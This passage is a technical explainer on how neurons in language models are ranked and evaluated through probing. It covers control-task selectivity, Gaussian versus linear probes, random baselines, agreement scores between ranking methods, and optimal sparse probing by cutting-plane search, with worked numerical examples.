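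*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, based on tests of a probing method that prompts the language model itself for the label. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that, when labels are random, the representation contributes nothing and all the accuracy comes from the probe.

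Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second. The difference must come from the layers, presumably because the first makes it easier to identify the word. On the real task, the probe scored 97.2% with the first layer and 96.6% with the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this lead, too, may come from word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

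Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the activations. When Antverg and Belinkov compare two probes on the same neurons, the comparison is fair because the activations are the same. A difference in selectivity between two rankings would be harder to interpret, because one ranking might place neurons that identify words higher.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a standard check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a task where the shortcut is position rather than word identity. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control task therefore gives every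 state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe that relies only on position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On the second control, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity. The average difference in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Why the Gaussian probe sometimes fails

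Adding neurons should never hurt an ideal classifier, because it could ignore the new ones. A linear probe can ignore a useless neuron by giving it a weight near zero. A Gaussian probe has no such weights and fits a distribution to every neuron it uses, so a bad fit on one neuron can make the prediction wrong.

Suppose a neuron stays close to 0 on verbs of both tenses, except for rare, large jumps unrelated to tense. By chance, more of the jumps in the training data fall on past-tense verbs. The probe fits an average of 0 for both tenses, but a standard deviation of 3 for past and 1 for present. When the neuron jumps to 5 on a new present-tense verb, the density of the past-tense Gaussian at that value is about 22,000 times that of the present-tense one. If the neuron is independent of the others, the probe multiplies the odds of past tense by that ratio, which can outweigh the evidence from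 all the other neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Russian animacy result to poor fits of this general kind. They argue that in such configurations, few or no dimensions that carry information about the attribute have a Gaussian distribution. The probe's accuracy levelled off early and then fell as they added neurons, in some cases to below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

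Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had seen a similar decline in 2020. Their estimates of mutual information fell after a certain number of neurons, although true mutual information can't fall when neurons are added. They therefore reported, for each set of neurons, the best score that any of its subsets had reached. This is a reasonable way to estimate a lower bound on the information in a set. But a curve of these scores can never fall, so it hides the point at which the classifier starts to fail.

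The failure affects the Gaussian *ranking* as well as the Gaussian probe, because greedy selection relies on the probe's predictions. If an informative neuron's activations are far from Gaussian, adding the neuron may not improve those predictions, so it can rank low even though another classifier could have used it.

### What accuracy does show about a ranking

When the classifier stays the same, differences in accuracy must come from the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that each of their probes was significantly more accurate with each of the three rankings than with the random order, and significantly more accurate with the random order than with the reversed rankings. All three methods therefore tend to rank informative neurons above uninformative ones. Accuracy does reflect ranking quality when scores are compared only within a single classifier.

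Using the same classifier with each ranking also showed that the better ranking depended on the number of neurons. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own, although one would expect a probe to do best with the ranking made from it. On larger sets, its own ranking was better.

The earlier three-neuron example shows how the small-set result can arise. Ranking by L2 weights puts the two identical neurons first, so a linear probe on the top two scores 84%, compared with 85% for the top two from the Gaussian ranking. A neuron's weight in a probe that reads all 768 neurons reflects its role alongside all the others, so it may be a poor guide to which ten neurons work best together.

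Antverg and Belinkov offer two explanations for the large-set result. Greedy selection tries every possible set of one neuron, but a smaller share of the possible sets as they get larger, so it becomes more likely to miss good ones. It also overlooks informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian, which matters more as fewer informative Gaussian neurons remain to be selected.

They conclude that the Gaussian ranking is best for small sets and the linear ranking for large ones, but their significance tests at 150 neurons support the second claim only for the linear probe. The Gaussian probe still did better with the Gaussian ranking. At that size, there may be no ranking that is better regardless of the classifier, as in the version of the two-by-two table where each probe does better with a different ranking.

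When each probe used its own ranking in these tests, as in the older practice, the Gaussian method was significantly ahead at 10 and 50 neurons and the linear method at 150. It would be a mistake to conclude from the result at 50 neurons that the Gaussian method ranks neurons better, because part of its lead came from its classifier. At that size, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe with five of the seven rankings, including some that were deliberately bad.

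The mean-difference ranking usually came third in these experiments, but it did much better when Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons and observed the model's output instead of training probes.

### Have later studies separated the two?

To avoid this problem, researchers should test every ranking with every classifier and include random and reversed rankings as baselines. Random baselines have become fairly common in 2026 studies of neuron selection, but testing every ranking with every classifier is less common.

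Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for neurons that predict when a language model will answer a medical question wrongly. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the neurons of one layer by individual AUROC, then compared logistic probes trained on the top *k* neurons with probes trained on *k* random ones. The top neurons did better mainly when *k* was below about 50, and by about 300 the two kinds of probe performed equally well. For BioMistral-7B, a probe on 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the probe on selected neurons and 0.769 for a probe on the whole layer. A high score on several hundred neurons therefore doesn't show that the ranking is good. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also plots results for selected neurons, chosen with an L1 penalty,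 next to those for random neurons.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used a fuller set of baselines in *NeuroActiSep*, which also predicts factual errors before the model answers. They ranked MLP neurons from all layers by a variant of the mean difference and trained a linear probe on sets of equal size, each as large as the model's activation vector between layers. The AUROC scores were:

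| Neurons given to the linear probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low score but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random row shows that at this size the top-ranked neurons do slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. The first and last rows alone would make the ranking look excellent, because the bottom-ranked neurons score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reversed baseline can't replace a random one, because a ranking can place useless neurons at the bottom without ordering the rest well.

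The classifier may also partly explain the low scores in the bottom row. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used a linear probe with an L2 penalty and did not rescale the activations. Neurons with small activations need large weights to influence such a probe, and the penalty discourages large weights. Some of the bottom neurons may therefore carry information that this probe could not use. The high-variance row was meant to deal with neurons that hardly vary, and its scores are higher, though still far below those of random neurons.

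The ranking did help for small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared top-ranked sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers. On TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and every size, and the margin was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, they never beat it for Qwen.

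This study also trained a second classifier, a neural network with three hidden layers, on rescaled activations. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the linear probe scored 0.742 on the selected neurons and 0.720 on the final layer's full activation vector. The neural network scored 0.833 and 0.839, respectively. Changing the classifier affected the score far more than changing the input, and the selected neurons' small lead disappeared with the neural network. Comparing the neural network on selected neurons with the linear probe on the full vector would have made the neurons appear to add 0.113. Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoided this by using the same classifier when comparing inputs, but they ran the random and reversed baselines only with the linear probe.

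*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks as a minimum standard for claims that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. The checks cover correlations with neurons outside the selected set, stability when the training data change, agreement between L1 and L2 rankings, the effect of altering the selected neurons compared with random ones, and overlap across datasets and models. They would catch many poor rankings that accuracy alone would miss. But none compares the probe's accuracy on the selected neurons with its accuracy on random neurons, or tests the selected neurons with a different classifier.

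## Do different ranking methods pick the same neurons?

Researchers have no list of the truly important neurons to check a ranking against, and Fan and colleagues argue that making one is infeasible. A neuron may respond to several concepts, different sets of neurons may carry the same concept, and nobody could annotate every neuron by hand for many models and concepts. In their 2023 paper, they instead used an idea from voting theory. They ran six ranking methods on the same activations and scored each method by how many of its top neurons the others also chose. They hypothesize that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative than the rest.

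### Accuracy and agreement favour different methods

Fan and colleagues first ran the usual accuracy test on BERT to show why they distrusted it. For each part-of-speech tag, they trained an unregularized linear classifier to tell words with the tag from an equal number of words without it, so guessing would score 0.5. With the top 30 neurons, average accuracy was 0.95 for the Ridge ranking (by weights in an L2-regularized probe) and 0.92 for mean difference, compared with 0.81 for 30 random neurons. With 100 neurons, the scores were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 respectively, so 100 random neurons did as well as the top 30 by mean difference.

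They concluded that the classifier can memorise the task and that it favours rankings made with a similar classifier. The evidence for this bias comes mostly from Ridge. The Lasso ranking (weights of an L1 probe) also comes from a linear classifier, but it beat mean difference by only 0.01 with 30 or 50 neurons and tied at 70 and 100. Since every set was tested with the same type of classifier, Ridge may lead only because its neurons work better together in a linear probe.

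Their two agreement scores both start from the overlap between the top-*k* sets of two methods, measured as intersection over union:

*o*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

AvgOverlap is a method's average overlap with the other methods. For *M* methods with top-*k* sets *S*₁ to *S*ₘ, the score of method *i* is

AvgOverlap(*i*) = Σ *o*(*S*ᵢ, *S*ⱼ) / (*M* − 1), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

NeuronVote also considers the order of the neurons. It follows the Borda count, an election system in which voters rank the candidates. Each of the other methods gives *k* points to its first neuron, *k* − 1 to its second, and so on down to 1. The *k* neurons with the most points form a set *S*best, and

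NeuronVote(*i*) = *o*(*S*ᵢ, *S*best)

Suppose *k* is 3 and the method under test picks neurons 1, 2 and 3, while three other methods give the lists (1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 5) and (2, 6, 3). The tested method's list and each other list share two of their four distinct neurons, so AvgOverlap is 0.5. In the vote, neuron 1 gets 6 points, neuron 2 gets 5, neuron 3 gets 3 and neuron 6 gets 2. The three highest-scoring neurons are the ones the tested method picked, so NeuronVote is 1. If the last two lists were reordered as (1, 5, 3) and (6, 2, 3), AvgOverlap would stay at 0.5. But neuron 6 would get 3 points and neuron 3 would get 2, so NeuronVote would fall to 0.5.

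The table compares both scores with accuracy for parts of speech in BERT. The agreement scores are averages over layers 1, 6 and 12 and over sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, and the accuracies are averages over all layers.

| Ranking | Accuracy, 30 neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | not tested | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso (L1) | 0.93 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
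| Ridge (L2) | 0.95 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | not tested | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Ridge has the highest accuracy but ranks fourth of six on AvgOverlap and fifth on NeuronVote. Fan and colleagues suggest that its top neurons are correlated and redundant, and may not be the best predictors of the concept. Their own accuracy test is evidence against this, but they distrust that test.

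Mean difference comes first on both agreement scores. It also had the highest NeuronVote in eight of nine combinations of model and layer for parts of speech, and in six of nine for a set of semantic labels. The other models were XLM-R and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. Because of these results, Fan and colleagues call mean difference the most consistent method.

### Which methods agree, and why?

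The average scores hide large differences between pairs of methods. In BERT's first layer, Fan and colleagues found that mean difference shared 66% of its top neurons with elastic net and 55% with Lasso. Elastic net and Lasso shared up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking overlapped little with the others. The overlap of over 60% given in the paper's summary therefore applies only to the closest pairs. These percentages also look higher than the AvgOverlap scores because they count shared neurons as a fraction of one set. Two sets of equal size that share 66% of their neurons have an intersection over union of about 0.49.

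Fan and colleagues see the agreement between mean difference, elastic net and Lasso as a good sign because the methods work so differently. But L1 probes have a built-in connection to mean difference. Imagine an L1 penalty so strong that every weight is zero, then weaken it gradually. With equal numbers of words in the two classes, the probe at first gives every word a probability of ½. If *y* is 1 for words with the concept and 0 for the others, the slope of the training loss for a neuron's weight is

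Σ (½ − *y*)*h* = *n*(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/4

where *n* is the number of words and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the neuron's averages without and with the concept. A weight leaves zero when the size of its slope exceeds λ₁. The first neuron to enter the probe is therefore the one with the largest mean difference. Later choices also depend on the neurons already in the probe, so the rankings can drift apart.

The same holds for elastic net, because the L2 penalty has no slope at zero. A very strong L2 penalty alone would make all the weights nearly proportional to the mean differences, so Ridge would rank neurons almost the same way as mean difference. At the strength used in this study, 0.01, the two rankings were not that similar. A method's agreement score therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the researcher chooses.

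Agreement also depends on the layer. The NeuronVote scores for parts of speech changed as follows between layers 6 and 12:

| Ranking | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |

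Fan and colleagues hypothesise that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain many highly correlated neurons. Lasso (L1) chooses among such neurons almost arbitrarily and Ridge (L2) does not, which would explain why Lasso's agreement fell in those layers while Ridge's rose slightly. They inferred the correlations from the scores, so the scores are not independent evidence for this explanation.

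### Agreement across languages

Antverg and Belinkov had already compared the top 100 neurons of their three rankings. For every combination of language, attribute and layer, the three rankings shared more neurons than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance (100³/768²). The linear and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped most, which Antverg and Belinkov find reasonable because both methods are meant to find neurons that separate the classes.

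Antverg and Belinkov also compared rankings across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the mean-difference rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 (100²/768). The Gaussian rankings had almost no overlap between languages, which Antverg and Belinkov describe as a possible weakness of that method.

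This figure comes from two closely related languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) reports that two languages share on average about 20% of their top 50 neurons, compared with 6.5% by chance in a layer of 768. Languages in the same group, such as Baltic, are more likely to share neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) instead ranked neurons by their effect on grammatical agreement, and found that most of the top 30 were specific to one language.

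The overlap between languages doesn't prove that a ranking is good or bad. Overlap may be low because the model uses different neurons for different languages. With mean difference, it may be high because the method ignores spread, so a neuron with unusually large activations can rank high for many concepts and languages. In XLM-R, the mean-difference sets overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, even between unrelated attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several attributes, but large activations could produce the same pattern.

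The choice of agreement measure matters here too. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by how selectively they respond to emotions in speech, separately for eight languages. The top 0.5% of neurons in two languages mostly had an intersection over union below 0.10, which the paper calls minimal. Random sets of that size would average about 0.0025, so 0.05 is twenty times chance. The scores of all the neurons also correlated between languages, mostly at 0.10 to 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in another. Two rankings can therefore be correlated even when their top sets share few neurons.

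### Does agreement mean that the neurons are right?

Voting works best when the ranking methods make independent mistakes. If several methods share a bias, they can agree on the wrong neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that differs from them. They argue that including many theoretically different methods reduces this risk, and that the pairwise comparison would reveal a lobby.

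Their own example shows how similar methods can raise each other's scores. They proposed a new method, MeanSelect, which divides a neuron's mean difference by the range of its activations on the concept. In BERT it received NeuronVote scores between 0.40 and 0.48, which they take as a reason to trust it. But mean difference was itself one of the voting methods, and MeanSelect overlapped with it most. Every further variant of mean difference would add another vote for the same neurons. As they say, the pairwise table reveals such a group, but we can't tell from it whether the group has picked the right neurons.

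Methods that agree can also fail together. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one of a layer's outputs. They set the 30% of rows ranked least important to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 98 and 830 with the two attribution methods they tested, which trace an output back through the network. It was about 140,000 when they ranked rows by average activation, and about 360,000 with a method that combines weights with the size of their inputs.

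Yet these two poor methods and a third, ranking by weight size, agreed well in the attention layers, with an average intersection over union of about 0.72. The attribution methods and their combination reached only 0.63 to 0.68, even though a combined ranking is more likely to agree with the two it was built from. In the MLP layers, the three simpler methods agreed less, at about 0.44. A vote in which the simpler methods outnumbered the attribution methods could easily have favoured the worse rankings.

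A method can also get a low agreement score because it finds good neurons the others miss. Fan and colleagues accept this, but consider a completely different set of good neurons "more theoretical than practical" if the ranking methods are diverse enough. The Gaussian method gives a practical reason to doubt that. It had the lowest agreement of the six methods, and Fan and colleagues suggest investigating it further, citing evidence that its probe memorises. But Antverg and Belinkov found that on small sets of neurons, even a linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The low agreement score therefore doesn't show that the Gaussian method's first few neurons are a poor choice.

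Two good rankings can also differ because the network holds the same information in several places. Suppose 50 groups of ten identical neurons carry a concept, and two methods each choose one neuron at random from every group. The two sets of 50 contain the same information but share only five neurons on average, for an intersection over union of about 0.05. Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 768 neurons would average about 0.03. Fan and colleagues recognise this problem and look for consensus, but two equally informative sets with so little overlap can't both get full credit under a consensus measure.

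### Stability and agreement in newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that redundancy among neurons is a practical problem. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 neurons that L1 probes had selected in Gemma 3 4B to predict false answers on three sets of questions. Nineteen had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When they ranked the neurons by L2 weights instead, only 0 to 25% of the L1 choices appeared in a top set of the same size. The L1 probes still predicted false answers, with AUROCs of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on open-domain questions.

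The probe for open-domain questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, although L1 selected no neurons in common for the two sets. Probes can evidently use a signal shared by both sets without giving the same neurons the highest weights.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compared the top neuron by causal effect with the top neuron by information gain, which measures how much information a neuron gives about the label. They were the same neuron in only one of five models, different neurons in the same attention head in three, and neurons in different heads in the fifth. In four of the models, including three where the two neurons differed, the top causal neuron alone had an AUROC of at least 0.969. The paper suggests that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal.

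*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared an existing method for finding language-specific neurons with its own. In layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods selected 90 and 91 neurons, with 34 in common. In layer 0, they selected 43 and 22, with one in common.

Disagreement between two ranking methods should count as a real difference only if it exceeds the variation within each method. Cavus and colleagues measured this variation by repeating their L1 selection on resampled training data, and the resulting sets had an average intersection over union of only 0.45 to 0.69. Wilam makes a similar check by generating two sets of prompts from the same description and selecting the top 5% of neurons from each. Two random selections would share 5% of their neurons. The overlap between the selections from the two prompt sets gives a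 practical ceiling, since selections for different concepts or training stages are unlikely to overlap more than two selections for the same one.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Eswar and colleagues computed their rankings from 8 texts and again from 128. The two average-activation rankings correlated at 0.994, but the method failed the deletion test. The attribution method with a perplexity of 830 was the least stable, and its two rankings correlated at 0.913.

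They also combined the two attribution methods' rankings with a Borda vote, which gave a perplexity of 66, compared with 98 for the better method alone. When they shuffled one ranking before the vote, perplexity rose to 119, so real agreement contributed to the improvement. Deleting only rows that both methods ranked among the least important gave 10.7, the best result. Agreement therefore helped identify rows the model didn't need, at least when both methods were already good.

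At the top of the ranking, however, removing important rows that only one attribution method had selected raised perplexity to 3.3 million, compared with 1.5 million for the top rows of the vote. A model is useless at either value, so the difference is weak evidence that the disputed rows matter more. A separate experiment gives better evidence that different methods can find different useful rows. Both attribution methods found rows whose removal made models refuse more harmful requests, yet the intersection over union of their top 1% was only 0.03 to 0.06.

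### Planting the answer

Another way to test a method for locating memorised information is to write new information into a small, known set of a language model's weights and check whether the method finds those weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They also tested methods on information the model had already memorised. They didn't know which weights stored it, so they removed the neurons each method selected and observed what the model forgot.

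*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes the results as promising for pruning-based methods, which learn which parts of a network can be removed. But removing the selected neurons often affected other memorised texts too. Planting the answer lets researchers score a method without a vote or a probe, but they choose where the information goes, and they put it in a small set of weights. A method that finds it there may still do badly on a concept like tense, which the network learned by itself and may have spread over many correlated neurons.

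## How does optimal sparse probing find the best k neurons?

*Optimal sparse probing* trains a probe and chooses its neurons together. Unlike the ranking methods described so far, it can prove, at least for small sets, that no other *k* neurons would give a lower training objective, and it finishes only when it has done so. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, using an algorithm that Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) had developed in *Sparse Classification* for problems such as finding the genes that distinguish two kinds of cancer.

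### Why a ranking may miss the best set

Suppose there are *n* examples with activation vectors *h*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, which are +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The problem is to choose weights *w* and a constant *b* that minimise

Σ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*) + (1/2γ) Σ *w*ⱼ², with at most *k* nonzero weights

The loss ℓ(*y*, *u*) is small when the probe's score *u* has the same sign as the label. It can be the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ʸᵘ), or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yu*), which Gurnee and colleagues used. A probe with the hinge loss is a support vector machine, or SVM. The second term is the L2 penalty, and a smaller γ makes it stronger.

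Training a probe on any one set of neurons is routine and takes little time, but the number of possible sets is very large. Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, yet even 50 neurons contain 536,878,650 sets of eight. Testing them all at a thousand probes per second would take six days. Testing every set of eight from the 768 neurons of a BERT layer would take about 90 million years.

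A ranking avoids this search but can miss the best set, as with neurons A, B and C earlier. There, one neuron was useless alone, but the same problem can arise when every neuron is informative by itself. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept is present when *a* + *b* is positive. A new set of three neurons has these activations:

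- Neuron 1 equals *a* + *b* plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Neuron 2 equals *a*.
- Neuron 3 equals *b*.

Neuron 1 alone classifies 95.5% of examples correctly, while neurons 2 and 3 each classify 75% correctly on their own. Together, neurons 2 and 3 classify every example correctly because their sum is exactly *a* + *b*. Neurons 1 and 2 together reach only 95.6%. The best sets are again not nested, so greedy selection, which starts with neuron 1, does not find the best pair.

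### Turning the choice of neurons into a convex problem

Bertsimas and colleagues describe the choice of neurons by a vector *s*, where *s*ⱼ is 1 if the probe may use neuron *j* and 0 otherwise. The function *c*(*s*) gives the lowest objective value a probe can reach with the selected neurons. The task is to find the *s* with at most *k* ones that minimizes *c*(*s*).

This only becomes useful once we know how *c*(*s*) changes with *s*. To find out, Bertsimas and colleagues use the *dual problem*, an equivalent maximisation. They give each score its own symbol, *z*ᵢ, and require that *z*ᵢ = *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*. They then replace each requirement with a multiplier αᵢ, which acts as a price for violating it. The objective becomes

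Σ [ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) − αᵢ*z*ᵢ] + Σ [*w*ⱼ²/2γ + *w*ⱼ Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ] + *b* Σ αᵢ

where the second sum runs over the selected neurons. For fixed prices, we can minimise the three parts separately:

- The first part depends on the loss and the labels but not on which neurons we selected. Its lowest value is −Σ ℓ*(*y*ᵢ, αᵢ), where ℓ* is a known function for each loss. For the hinge loss, it is simply *y*α, with *y*α restricted to between −1 and 0.
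- The second part is lowest when *w*ⱼ = −γ Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ, which contributes −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ)² for each selected neuron.
- The third part has a lowest value only if the prices add up to zero.

Because the loss is convex, the highest value we can reach by varying the prices equals the cost we started with:

*c*(*s*) = max over α of { −Σ ℓ*(*y*ᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ (Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ)² }, with Σ αᵢ = 0

In this form, *s*ⱼ only multiplies a term. For fixed prices, the expression in braces is therefore linear in *s*, so its graph is a flat plane. The cost is the highest of many such planes, which makes it a convex function of *s*. Its slope for neuron *j* is

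*g*ⱼ = −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ)²

where the prices come from the trained probe. With the logistic loss, the size of αᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label for example *i*. A neuron therefore has a steep slope if its activations separate the classes among the examples the current probe gets wrong. Training a single probe gives the slopes of all the neurons, including those it doesn't use.

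Optimal sparse probing starts from the mean-difference ranking, as a very strong L1 penalty does. When a logistic probe has no neurons yet and the classes are the same size, sorting neurons by slope gives this ranking. Adding neurons changes the slopes because it changes the remaining errors.

### Cuts that rule out untested sets

A convex function never lies below its tangents. Once we have trained a probe on a set *t*, we therefore have a lower bound on the cost of every other set:

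*c*(*s*) ≥ *c*(*t*) + Σⱼ *g*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)

This bound is called a *cut*, and the method is a cutting-plane algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Start with a set of at most *k* neurons. Bertsimas and colleagues get theirs from Lasso, the L1-penalised probe.
2. Train a probe on the current set and record its cost and its cut.
3. Find the set for which the recorded cuts allow the lowest cost. No set can cost less than this value, so it is a lower bound on the optimum.
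4. Stop if the lower bound has reached the lowest cost found so far. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new set.

A version of the *a* + *b* problem with eight examples is small enough to work through by hand. In the four positive examples, neurons 1, 2 and 3 have the activations (1.5, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0), (1.5, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1). The activations of neurons 2 and 3 always add up to 1, while neuron 1's activation differs from 1 by 0.5. The four negative examples have the same activations with the signs reversed. Another 47 neurons are useless because their activations are uncorrelated with the labels and with the first three neurons, which brings the total to 50 neurons and 1,225 pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, the loss is ½(*y* − *u*)², which is also convex, and γ is 1.

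We start with neurons 1 and 2, a pair that greedy selection could choose. The trained probe gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.31, and its cost is 0.92. The slopes are −0.19 for neuron 1, −0.05 for neuron 2, −1.18 for neuron 3 and 0 for the useless neurons. The first cut is therefore

*c*(*s*) ≥ 0.92 + 0.19(1 − *s*₁) + 0.05(1 − *s*₂) − 1.18*s*₃

For the pair {1, 3}, this gives 0.92 + 0.05 − 1.18 = −0.21, the lowest value for any pair, so the algorithm tests {1, 3} next. The table shows the highest lower bound for each kind of pair as the algorithm adds cuts.

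| Pair | Cut from {1, 2} | Plus cut from {1, 3} | Plus cut from {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| {1, 3} | −0.21 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| {2, 3} | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| 1 and a useless neuron | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 and a useless neuron | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 3 and a useless neuron | −0.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Two useless neurons | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| **Lower bound on the optimum** | −0.21 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
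| **Lowest cost found** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

After the third cut, the two bottom rows both equal 0.80. This proves that the pair {2, 3} is optimal, though the algorithm has trained probes on only three of the 1,225 pairs.

The loop always ends because there are finitely many sets and each cut gives the exact cost of the set it came from. If step 3 proposes a set the algorithm has already tested, the lower bound must have reached that set's cost. In the worst case, though, the algorithm could test very many sets first. If we stop it early, the gap between the two bottom rows is the most by which an untested set could be better.

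Solving step 3 from scratch after every cut would be slow. Bertsimas and colleagues instead had a commercial solver, Gurobi, add the cuts during a single *branch-and-bound* search. The search splits the possible sets of neurons into those with a particular neuron and those without it, then splits each group again by another neuron. It discards a group once the lower bound on the group's objective value reaches the lowest value found so far.

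### Optimal for one penalty

The result depends on the L2 penalty. If we make the penalty in the eight-example problem four times as strong (γ = ¼), the algorithm finishes after two cuts but gives a different answer. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} now each have an objective value of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for {2, 3}. Neurons 2 and 3 are still the only pair that gives *a* + *b* exactly, but they need larger weights than neuron 1 to produce the same scores.

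The formula for the slopes contains γ, so a stronger penalty tends to make the cuts flatter and their bounds tighter, which helps the algorithm finish faster. Gurnee and colleagues note that the penalty often has to be fairly high for the algorithm to converge quickly. The proof of optimality holds only for the chosen penalty and, in their experiments, only among the 50 neurons that passed the mean-difference filter. It also concerns the training objective, so another set of neurons could still predict held-out examples better.

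### Does the algorithm find the true variables?

To test whether their method finds the right variables, Bertsimas and colleagues created datasets with 1,000 variables, of which only 30 affected the label. Neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.3. The number of examples ranged from 100 to 1,300, and the results are averages over ten datasets.

Bertsimas and colleagues set both the exact method and Lasso to select 30 variables. Both found more of the true variables as the data grew, and eventually found them all. The exact method needed somewhat fewer examples and predicted new data better.

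The difference was larger when the methods had to choose the number of variables based on validation performance. With up to 1,900 examples, the number the exact method chose approached 30. Lasso also found the true variables but kept many false ones, even with the most data, probably because the L1 penalty shrinks the weights of the true variables too. Weakening the penalty restores these weights but also lets false variables in.

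The exact method also ran faster with more data. With few examples, it needed thousands of cuts and reached its three-minute time limit, but with many it needed fewer than twenty cuts and finished in a few seconds. Presumably more data makes the true set easier to distinguish, so each cut rules out more of the other sets. Lasso was still faster, at under a second.

In one run with 600 examples, the algorithm found the optimal set quickly and spent much of its time raising the lower bound to prove that the set was optimal. A run that reaches its time limit may therefore have found the best set without proving that it is the best.

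The real data in the 2017 preprint came from 1,145 lung-cancer patients, with measurements of 14,858 genes, and the task was to distinguish two types of tumour. AUC is another name for AUROC.

| Probe | Genes, exact method | AUC, exact method | Genes, Lasso | AUC, Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50 | 0.9816 | 171 | 0.9865 |
| SVM | 30 | 0.9750 | 172 | 0.9697 |

The exact method used far fewer genes, losing little accuracy with logistic regression and none with the SVM. This doesn't show that it found the right genes, because the right genes weren't known. Sparser solutions can lose more accuracy than this. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the exact logistic method used three variables and misclassified 6.2% of cases, while Lasso used ten and misclassified 2.7%.

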